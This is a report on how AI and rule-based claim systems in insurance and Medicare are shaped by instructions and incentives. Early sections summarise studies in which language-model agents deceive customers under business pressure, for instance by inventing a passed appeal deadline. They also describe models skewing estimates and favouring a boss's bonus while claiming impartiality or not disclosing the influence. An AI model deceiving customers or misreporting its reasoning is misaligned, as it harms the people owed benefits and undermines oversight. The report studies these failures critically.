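| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 84% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 44% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 86% |

A model's response to a dishonest order is a poor guide to what it will do when given only a business reason. MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro obeyed the order about equally often, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro often made false claims when given just the business reason. An insurer choosing between them would need to test both situations.

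False claims were most common in different services for different models, so the results don't show that insurance is better or worse than refunds or billing. The type of false claim varied less, and in every service except debt collection, 82% to 96% of them involved an invented or misstated company rule.

In the paper's insurance example, a patient whose MRI claim was denied asks whether she can appeal, which the rules allow. When ordered to deceive, Claude Sonnet 5 told her that the deadline had passed. If she believes this, she won't appeal, and the denial will stand.

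The models made false claims about as often to customers who trusted the agent as to suspicious ones, but the claims succeeded much more often with trusting customers. Among the 11 models that made enough false claims to study, about 18% of the false claims made with a business reason alone succeeded against suspicious customers and 58% against trusting ones. In most services, success meant that the customer didn't notice and went without what the company owed. A language model played the customers, following a script about trust, so real people might be easier or harder to fool.

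The 24% average reflects a strong business reason, and an ordinary cost target would probably have a weaker effect. In the refund example, the note described a cash refund as a serious failure on the agent's record and told the agent to avoid one "by any means available", which a human employee might take as a hint to lie.

The test also counts invented fees and deadlines as false claims, even if the agent tells the customer about the correct option at some point. Excluding conversations in which the agent mentioned that option lowers the rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models the researchers could check. People who also labelled a sample rejected about 9% of the false claims that GPT-5.1 had identified in it. These corrections lower the estimate, but they don't explain the gap between the neutral note and the business reason.

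The researchers also tested whether further training could make a model more honest. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on conversations in which it had given customers what the company owed. On new cases with the business reason, the share of conversations in which it made a false claim fell from 51% to 40%, a statistically clear improvement. Similar training had no clear effect on a larger Qwen model, which was tested on fewer conversations. Training Llama-3.1-8B towards the company's preferred outcome didn't clearly increase false claims either, though all of this training was fairly light.

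Training based on GPT-5.1's judgments of which conversations contained a false claim had a less expected result. In conversations with the neutral note, the share of false claims that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77%, whether the training selected for honesty or for deception. The margins of error are wide, but an insurer that retrains its model should still check both how many false statements the model makes and whether customers can still spot them.

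Models can also fail in the customer's favour. Zhang (2025) found in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* that users could talk five widely used models into concessions that company policy forbids, most easily in airline support.

### Who the model reports to

An operator can influence a model without giving it a business goal. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) varied only whether the instructions placed the model under a fictional company's chief executive, its board or an outside audit firm. The instructions always told the model to be objective. Eight models advised the company on whether to fund a research programme, a marketing campaign or new equipment. Their input showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and that the forecast was either slightly above or slightly below that figure. Cutting research or marketing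 would raise income enough to earn the bonus, while cutting the equipment wouldn't affect the bonus.

The researchers scored each recommendation by the share of the budget it cut. When the forecast fell short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive cut research and marketing by 8.1 percentage points more than when the forecast exceeded it. The difference was 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5 for those reporting to the board. The equipment decision showed no such pattern.

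Even an impartial adviser might cut spending when income is short, so the evidence for loyalty is the gap between the chief executive's 8.1 points and the auditor's 4.3, which was only marginally significant. A follow-up on four models, which kept the boss the same and changed who would get the bonus, strengthens the case. Cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus would go to the model's own boss and by 4.2 points when it would go to another executive.

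Suppose a claims manager's bonus depends on keeping payments below a quarterly target, and the model can see both the target and the total paid so far. An auditor should check whether the model becomes stricter as the total approaches the target. Keeping both figures from the model would be safer. In *MetLife v. Glenn*, the Supreme Court said that an insurer's conflict of interest matters less when it takes similar steps with its staff, such as separating those who decide claims from those concerned with the company's finances.

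If the model has to be given the figures, the wording of the safeguard matters. Telling four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation cut the increase from 9.7 points to 1.9. A more general request to consider all stakeholders reduced the increase by only about 3% in the three models that had responded most clearly to the bonus.

The study covers investment decisions and fairly old models, which So and Imas chose after pilot tests so that some would be more responsive than others. Three of the eight models showed no significant increase when they reported to the chief executive. An insurer can't use these results to predict how its own model will behave, but they are a reason to examine whom the model reports to as well as the stated objective.

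### One set of priorities for every patient

A model still has values when the profit target and the boss's bonus are removed. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 American physicians the same 50 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. The researchers asked every model about every dilemma ten times.

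The physicians were divided on 24 of the 50 cases, in which no more than 70% of them favored the same recommendation. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no more likely to vary on the cases that divided the physicians. Rewording a case changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time. Older models changed their answers much more readily in the insurance-policy experiment described earlier, though that experiment altered the form of the question.

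To infer priorities from these choices, the researchers used four values common in medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and treating people justly. They scored each recommendation +1 for a value it promoted, −1 for one it violated and 0 otherwise. For each value, they subtracted the second recommendation's score from the first's to get a difference, Δ. They then looked for the weights *w* that best explained a model's choices:

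log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄

In the psychiatric case, holding the patient scores better on doing good and avoiding harm, and worse on autonomy and justice. A model that repeatedly chooses options like this gets higher weights for doing good and avoiding harm.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among most of the physicians. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages depend heavily on how the recommendations were scored. When other physicians rescored them, only two of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four values. The finding that models answer consistently is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the scores.

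Consistency can be good in claims work. Suppose 55% of an insurer's physician reviewers would refuse the rehabilitation patient another week and 45% would approve it. Her treatment then depends on which reviewer opens her file. A single model would decide all cases like hers the same way.

The model's consistency puts her at a disadvantage when she appeals. A second physician reviewing the file afresh would have a 45% chance of approving the week, but her appeal has almost no chance if the insurer uses the same model again and it consistently refuses such requests. Equal treatment is also less attractive if nobody chose the priorities the model applies to everyone, or if most of the plan's members would reject them.

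A reviewer might not notice the problem from reading the model's explanations, which covered an average of 86% of the values at stake on both sides of a case. An explanation could discuss the patient's independence and the risk of a fall evenly, even though the model nearly always favors the same side.

An insurer could learn more by running several models on the same file. Chandak and colleagues found that the models' priorities did not vary significantly more or less than the physicians' did. If the models disagree about the extra week, the insurer can send the file to a person. Someone would still have to choose which models to include and how to handle disagreements.

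The study tested medical advice, where a doctor may recommend what the patient wants most, but a coverage reviewer has to decide whether the plan covers it. The physicians were also volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, and everyone had to choose between two options. The figures therefore can't predict how a model would decide claims, but the same values could affect how it interprets "medically necessary."

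### Preferences that the model doesn't disclose

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect its answers when the user wants unbiased answers. Most of their tests are not about insurance, but several involve steps that a claims system also performs.

In one test, a user asked a model to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said they had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In other trials, the researchers swapped the causes. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should have given estimates that favored the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

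In one example, the good donation depended on Claude Opus 4.6 giving an estimate below 40 million. In a summary of its reasoning, the estimate starts at 54 million spots, falls to 48 million and then 41 million, and ends at 36 million. The summary also includes repeated promises to give an honest estimate that ignores the bet.

A claims system faces a similar risk if it asks a model for the probability of coverage and also gives it the payment threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a model biased towards sick claimants might report 0.52 when it would otherwise have reported 0.47, and one biased towards the company might do the opposite. Nobody has shown that this happens with claims, but the insurer can easily guard against it by keeping the threshold in separate software and not giving it to the model.

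Irrelevant details in a file can also affect decisions. The researchers asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet randomly attributed them to different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3, also made by Anthropic, 37% of the time and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. The agents never mentioned the labels' influence in their reports to the user.

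On a set of everyday questions, telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's agent, Codex. Telling them exactly which two columns to load removed it in both. An insurer could similarly withhold the hospital's name or the patient's employer when those facts don't bear on coverage. But some personal details matter. If the insurer removed everything about the rehabilitation patient's home, the model couldn't consider the stairs.

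A model's preferences can also influence the evidence it shows people. In another test, a user who was thinking of changing jobs asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about making dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. A model that prepares claims for physicians makes similar choices about which guidelines to cite and how to summarise them, so its preferences could affect the outcome even when a person makes the final decision.

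In an exploratory test of effort, the researchers told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to various recipients, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model stopped. The models made more attempts for recipients they rated highly, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar pattern could affect how persistently a claims system chases missing documents. However, the recipients were mostly organisations, so the test doesn't show that a model would work harder for some patients than for others. An insurer could check by counting how often its system follows up on incomplete claims from different groups.

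Insurers also shouldn't rely on a model to choose claims for an audit at random. When users asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, GPT-5.5 tended to pick the one it had rated higher. Giving it a clock as a source of random numbers reduced the bias but didn't remove it, because the model often read the time first and then decided which activity the number stood for. Having a random number generator select the claims avoids the problem.

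Betley and colleagues infer these values from answers and behaviour, so other explanations are possible. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of developers. A model with a low score might be good at setting its preferences aside, or it might not have any. The researchers suggest that some of the bias may be a side effect of training models to care about good outcomes, including through developers' published rules for their models. That would explain the preferences but not why the models fail to disclose them.

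### Testing a real claims system

These experiments give good reason to treat every line of a model's instructions as part of its objective, including lines about the business or the reporting structure. But they don't show that those lines make a particular insurer's model deny more claims, because the profit instruction moved some models by 20 points and others hardly at all, and an insurer's coded rules or human reviewers could block or amplify what the model does. A high denial rate wouldn't show this either, since a strict policy or poor training data could produce the same rate.

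The insurer can test whether the business language in its instructions affects the model's decisions. It would run the same set of doubtful claims, perhaps built like the synthetic files in *InsClaimBench*, with three versions of the instructions: the current text, one without the business language, and one that replaces that language with an instruction to pay whatever the contract requires. If the current text leads to fewer payments or fewer referrals to a physician than the version without business language, that language is affecting decisions.

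The test has to be fairly large. If the system pays half of the doubtful claims under one version and 56.8% under another, the insurer needs roughly 840 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more runs. But a 6.8-point shift is worth testing for, because it would change 6,800 decisions in every 100,000 doubtful claims.

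The insurer should also repeat the test whenever it changes models. In the giraffe experiment and similar ones, Qwen3.6 showed much less bias than Qwen3.5, and Kimi K2.6 showed less than Kimi K2.5. A different update could increase bias, even if the insurer kept its instructions the same.

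## What have systems in use been rewarded for?

An insurer that tests every line of its model's instructions can still miss rewards that lie outside the model. The company that runs the system may earn more from some decisions than from others, and managers may set targets that pressure staff to follow the software. Private companies usually keep such terms secret. The best public example is a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, because the government has published the formula it uses to pay the companies that review requests.

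### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government itself pays for care, has rarely required prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, extended it to 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, assigned one technology company to each state and encouraged the companies to use AI.

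The companies in the pilot must apply Medicare's existing national and local coverage rules, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims apply the same rules, but CMS pays them based on what their reviews cost, according to the Senate record in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The companies in the pilot receive a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend.

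There is a reasonable case for the pilot. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, so they earn more by performing more, and almost nobody checked in advance whether the services in the pilot were needed. CMS chose services that are mostly elective, have published coverage criteria and have a history of suspected waste or fraud. Bair considers that choice defensible. Avoiding an unnecessary spinal implant also spares the patient the risks of surgery.

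A doctor can ask for approval before performing a service, or perform it and send in the bill. If she asks first, CMS expects the company to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Software can approve a request without human help, but a clinician has to review every refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation". The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with a specialist. If she sends in the bill without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

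### What a denial earns

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the pay rules. For each request that the company refuses, if the refusal stands, CMS pays

payment = *B* × (1 − *h*) × 0.25 × *q*.

*B* is a regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in the state for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount *h* is the percentage of claims for that service that Medicare's regular contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because the government would have saved that money anyway. The term *q* depends on the company's quality score and can be 1, 0.95 or 0.9.

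Suppose the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 3%, the figure CMS used as an example when it invited companies to apply. A company with a good quality score then earns $2,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $485, from a denial that stands. It earns nothing from an approval, and it pays for the review either way. A share below 25% would weaken the incentive to deny but not remove it. At 15%, ignoring the discount, a denial would earn $300 and an approval would still earn nothing.

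When a doctor performs the service first and the company denies the claim, CMS applies the same 25% to what Medicare would have paid on that claim.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies "will only be compensated if they reduce wasteful, inappropriate care". CMS can't directly observe how much inappropriate care a company prevented, so it counts denials that nobody reversed as a stand-in, much as cost is used to measure medical need. This measure works well when a doctor drops a request she couldn't justify, but the company earns the same $485 when she could have justified it and ran out of time or patience.

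A refusal can qualify for payment even if it doesn't rest on a medical judgment. A company may refuse a request for technical errors or too little documentation, and it can be paid for that refusal if no resubmission succeeds within 120 days. It must dismiss a request that lacks basic details such as a valid Medicare number, and it earns nothing for a dismissal. If the company telephones the doctor's office for a missing scan and then approves the request, it spends money on the call and earns nothing for the approval.

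### How far the safeguards go

CMS relies first on clinicians, requiring a licensed reviewer to confirm that each refused request fails Medicare's criteria. This should catch gross errors by the software, and it makes a denial slightly more expensive than an approval. But the reviewers work for the company that earns the payment, and people who see a machine's recommendation often follow it. In a letter to CMS published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), senators wrote that AI tools had raised denial rates even with people involved, partly because of the reviewers' incentives.

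CMS also makes only one payment per patient and service within 120 days. If a company refuses the same request three times, it earns $485 once but pays for all three reviews. CMS argues that this encourages companies to decide correctly the first time.

Whether it does depends on how often doctors fight back. Suppose a clinician's review of a denial costs the company $50 and handling a successful resubmission costs another $100 (both figures are illustrative). If doctors get a fraction *r* of wrongful denials reversed, the company's average gain from a wrongful denial, compared with approving the request, is

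$485 × (1 − *r*) − $50 − $100 × *r*.

If doctors reverse half of the wrongful denials, the company gains an average of $142.50 from each one. The gain disappears only when they reverse about 74%. For a cheap service with a benchmark of $400, a denial earns $97, and wrongful denials stop being profitable once doctors reverse about 24% of them. The rule therefore discourages careless denials of cheap services much more than of expensive ones. It also gives a company a financial reason to be more careful with doctors who tend to resubmit than with those who give up.

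CMS audits decisions against the coverage criteria, so it can find a wrongful denial even if the doctor and patient accepted it. The audit results count towards the company's quality score, along with measures such as timeliness. A score of 85% or more earns full payment, a score from 60% to 84% reduces payment by 5%, and a lower score reduces it by 10%.

The reduction applies to every payment in the quarter, so a company due $4 million could lose $400,000. But that is small compared with what it could gain from extra denials. If the services cost the same, about 11% more payable denials would make up for the largest quality penalty. A company with the worst score and 1,112 payable denials would earn more than one with a top score and 1,000. CMS can also withhold payments, demand a corrective plan or end the company's participation, and a company that hopes to stay in the six-year programme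 has good reason to fear being removed. But those penalties are at CMS's discretion, so they deter companies only if CMS seems willing to use them.

The toughest-sounding safeguard, the loss of payment after a successful appeal, has a large gap because nobody can file a Medicare appeal against a refused request. The doctor must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, perform the procedure without approval, bill for it and have the claim denied. Many doctors and patients would rather not take that risk with a $2,000 procedure. If they abandon the treatment, there is no claim to appeal and the company loses no payment.

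When an appeal does succeed, CMS takes back the $485, which leaves the company roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request at the start. The company pays no specific fine for the denial.

A company must also exempt doctors from the reviews if they have submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. It can set a more lenient standard but not a stricter one. The exemption saves the company the cost of reviewing a reliable doctor's requests, but it also ends its chance of earning anything from them. Since the company's own decisions determine a doctor's approval rate, CMS would be wise to check doctors who fall just short of 90%.

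CMS could remove the reward for denial by reimbursing the companies' costs, as it does for its regular contractors, or by paying a fixed fee for each accurate decision. A company paid only for its costs would have less reason to look hard for waste. Paying for accuracy would require many more audits to establish which decisions were accurate.

### What happened to the care

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the listed services in 2024 and 2025, before the pilot, and from January to June 2026, after it began. They then compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country (HealthDay, 2026).

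Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the remaining services fell by 19.5%. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that procedures Medicare planned to include but never did showed no real drop. If something else, such as a shortage of surgeons, had been reducing care in those states, these procedures would probably have fallen too, so it's fairly safe to conclude that the new requirement caused the decline.

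Nobody can tell from these figures whether patients needed the missing care, because the researchers counted procedures. The count is one lower whether a doctor withdrew a pointless request, a company wrongly refused a patient, or a patient is still waiting for an answer. Neprash said in a statement that the researchers could not yet answer "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

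The gap for injections was about 21% from January to March and about 9% from April to June. Some of the early gap may have come from delays that eased as the companies cleared their backlogs, though doctors' offices may also have learned how to fill in the forms. For the other services, the gap narrowed only from 21% to 18%.

The study also can't separate the effects of AI or the pay formula from the effect of requiring permission, which makes people do less of almost anything. To isolate the formula's effect, CMS would need to pay companies reviewing the same services for their costs in some places and a share of the savings in others.

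Researchers looked for harm from an earlier Medicare programme that required prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. Medicare's regular contractors did the reviews. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* reports a large fall in rides, with no evidence of increases in emergency ambulance use, emergency department visits, unplanned hospital admissions or total spending. This suggests that much of the earlier use was waste, and that Medicare can reduce waste without giving reviewers a share of the savings. However, the programme began in states with unusually heavy use, so there was more waste to find.

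CMS has said it will monitor similar outcomes in WISeR, possibly including surgery, hospital admissions, deaths and new prescriptions for pain medicine. If patients who would have had an injection start taking more painkillers or having more operations, that would suggest at least some of them needed the injection.

### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. The records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters and the replies.

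CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments. Only the letter to Virtix Health, in Washington, raised the possibility of improper denials. CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about Virtix's compliance with the pilot's rules, and objected that some decision letters were blank or unfinished.

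Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which joined about a month after the others, blamed technical problems and a compressed schedule, and said that clinical review had not suffered. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. In *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, on its website, Virtix says it joined the pilot because it believed it could do the work with speed, accuracy and respect. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot, reports that CMS ordered Virtix in June to submit a corrective plan for missing its deadlines.

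In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks. EFF found a status report in which one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. It also found comments from Ohio doctors whose patients were in severe pain while they waited.

But the pay formula doesn't explain the delays well. A company earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered, and lateness lowers its quality score. The rushed launch is a better explanation, since the pilot began only six months after CMS announced it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That plan would have earned the company nothing, so it is some evidence against the view that the companies will always seek denials. Innovaccer may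 have had little choice, though, because it described automatic approval as the only path available.

The denial figures are more direct evidence about the incentive. Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, in Texas, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. All the companies work under the same formula, so the formula alone can't explain the difference between Virtix and Cohere. The mix of services, local coverage rules, the quality of doctors' paperwork and the companies' own software could all contribute. A high denial rate also doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, and someone would have to review a sample of Virtix's files to find out how many requests it should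 have approved.

The pilot's future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR in effect transferred decision-making authority to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the stopgap spending law that Congress later passed, which expires on December 11, 2026, left the pilot running.

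### Cigna's PxDx

Private insurers don't publish anything like the WISeR formula, so outsiders have had to infer the rewards from leaked documents, former employees and court filings. In a 2023 investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system checks whether Cigna's list accepts the combination of procedure and diagnosis on a claim. Cigna pays if it does; otherwise, the system passes the claim to one of the company's doctors to deny.

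According to the investigation, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters it took about ten seconds to sign off a batch of 50. Nobody can read a medical file at that speed, so if the figures are right, whoever wrote the list of acceptable combinations had effectively made the decisions in advance.

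The reporters also obtained a 2014 document about adding a nerve test to the list. Cigna expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year for the test and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. In another document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At $135, many patients would reasonably decide that an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. These estimates don't prove that the denials were wrong, since an insurer may properly refuse a test that doesn't suit the diagnosis.

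Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and speeds up payment for common low-cost tests. It also said that most claims going through the system are paid automatically, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. The last point is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who has to pay for one test may hesitate to have the next.

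In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They allege that their plans promised a doctor's medical judgment and that they instead got a computer match with a signature. In March 2025, the judge allowed important parts of the case to proceed, including claims for benefits under ERISA, the federal law on employer plans. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not find that Cigna had denied claims improperly.

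PxDx uses coded rules, so it would probably fall outside the definition of AI in the state regulators' survey. An auditor could check its list directly, but only if Cigna shared it.

### nH Predict

A tool called nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with records of about six million others. The company behind it, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020. UnitedHealthcare and Humana have both used the tool in their Medicare Advantage plans.

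The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the member's health. The insurer keeps the money it saves when a patient goes home earlier. This reward applies to every insurer in the programme, whatever software it uses. It can encourage good care as well as bad, because an insurer that prevents a fall also avoids paying for another hospital stay.

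Individual employees at UnitedHealth reportedly also had an incentive to follow the algorithm. Ross and Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the number of days the algorithm predicted, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target is an average across many patients, it leaves employees little room to adjust for facts the algorithm lacks, such as stairs in a patient's home.

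The tool predicts a patient's stay from how long similar patients stayed in the past, but under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether that patient still needs skilled care. An average can be accurate for the group and still be too short for many people in it. A target like this turns the average into a limit on each patient's stay, because staff have to match it.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan for what a patient will need, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Humana says that it keeps a person involved whenever it uses AI, and that it bases decisions on patients' needs, clinicians' judgment and Medicare's guidelines. A physician may well make the formal decision in every case, but the effect on patients depends on how often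 the physician departs from the predicted date. Neither company has published that figure.

The best independent evidence is a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, *Refusal of Recovery*. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization of care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. UnitedHealth responded that the report mischaracterised its practices and left out Medicare's demand for closer scrutiny of such care. The increase comes from the company's records, but it is an inference that nH Predict caused it, because other things changed in those years, including the pandemic and the rules on hospital stays.

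In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that the insurer used the tool to override doctors and that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the figure can't establish how often the tool is wrong overall. In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed because, according to the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

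*Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, makes similar allegations about Humana's use of the tool. The judge let part of that case continue in August 2025. Neither ruling decided whether the insurers wrongly ended anyone's care. For the surviving Minnesota claims, the families need to show only that the insurer promised one kind of decision and delivered another, not that using an algorithm is unlawful.

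### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that cost about $47 million and was meant partly to find people who had lied to get benefits. The government later counted the system's errors, which did not come from learned behaviour because MiDAS used coded rules.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, and under one rule the system could spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. If a man earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits honestly, this would show him earning $400 every week of the quarter. He would appear to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

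The system then sent him a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking. If he didn't answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. Silence counted as proof of intent, which is a very low standard of evidence for an accusation of dishonesty. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and take the money from his wages and tax refunds.

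The state later reviewed the findings. Of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone between October 2013 and September 2015, 85% were wrong. Another 22,589 cases had involved some human work, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the human reviewers contributed. But the 44% error rate is a reason not to assume that human involvement makes the decisions reliable.

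The agency also earned money from penalties. According to press accounts, its receipts from them rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Bad design explains most of what happened, and there is no good evidence that officials set out to accuse innocent people. But the income still mattered, because an agency is slower to look for its mistakes when they bring in money.

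The main litigation is over. The agency settled a federal case in 2017 and agreed to review the findings. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages if it had violated their right to due process under the state constitution, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. By then, some claimants had waited about seven years, and many had lost savings or gone bankrupt.

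### Stated policy, reward and behaviour compared

| System | Stated policy | What brought a reward | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR | Apply Medicare's existing coverage rules | Denials that stand, at 25% of average cost before adjustments | Listed services fell by 15.0% to 19.5%; long delays; very different denial rates between companies |
| PxDx | Pay matching claims and have a doctor decide the rest | Savings on small claims and on doctors' time | Doctors reportedly denied claims in batches, at 1.2 seconds each |
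| nH Predict | Clinicians decide under Medicare's criteria | Shorter stays, reportedly backed by staff targets | UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital doubled in two years; the cause is disputed |
| MiDAS | Find people who lied to get benefits | Penalty income | 85% of the findings made by computer alone were wrong |

In all four cases the stated policy was neutral between paying and refusing, but the financial incentives favoured refusing. That alone doesn't show that the incentives caused the behaviour. Michigan's errors came largely from a crude rule about wages, and WISeR's delays from a hurried launch. Insurers that use none of these tools also have a reason to deny claims, and doctors paid per procedure have a reason to request too many.

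The evidence is also much better for some systems than for others. Only Michigan reopened tens of thousands of decisions and published how many were wrong. For PxDx and nH Predict, the companies hold the equivalent records, and the plaintiffs will have to get them through the courts.

WISeR would be easier to check, because CMS already audits the companies' decisions. If CMS published each company's rate of wrongful denials, including denials of requests that no doctor resubmitted, outsiders could see whether the companies that deny the most also make the most mistakes. CMS could also publish the rate of wrongful approvals, because a company that approved every request would have no wrongful denials.

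## Who has the right to choose the values?

Even if Medicare published every company's error rates, someone would still have to decide how many wrongful denials are acceptable, and patients could fairly ask who gave that person the job. Who should choose the values is a separate question from which values are best. Suppose an insurer's chief actuary privately sets a payment threshold of 0.25, which most members would also have chosen after a careful discussion. The members have a good threshold, but only by luck, and the actuary can change it without telling them. If an elected board instead holds public hearings and settles on 0.6, members who think this is too strict can still accept that the board was entitled to choose it.

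Political philosophers call this entitlement legitimacy. Insurers, policyholders, lawmakers, clinicians, arbitrators and the developers of language models all have some claim to it.

### The insurer

The insurer wrote the contract, set the premium and, in many plans, loses money when claims exceed its forecast. The best argument for letting it choose is that people want different plans. Some would accept a strict plan in return for a low premium, while others would pay more for one that gives patients the benefit of the doubt. If each insurer picks its own values and competes for customers, both groups can get what they want, whereas a single national rule would disappoint one of them.

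Letting insurers choose the values works only if customers can compare how insurers treat doubtful claims, and they mostly can't. Insurers also have a financial interest in the choice, since a company that counts only its own losses will refuse many claims that are probably valid. And when an employer pays the claims, the insurer that runs the software can't argue that it should choose because it bears the cost.

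An insurer can decide what to promise, but writing the contract doesn't generally give it the right to decide what the words mean. Under an individual policy, courts usually read an unclear promise in the customer's favour.

### What customers agree to

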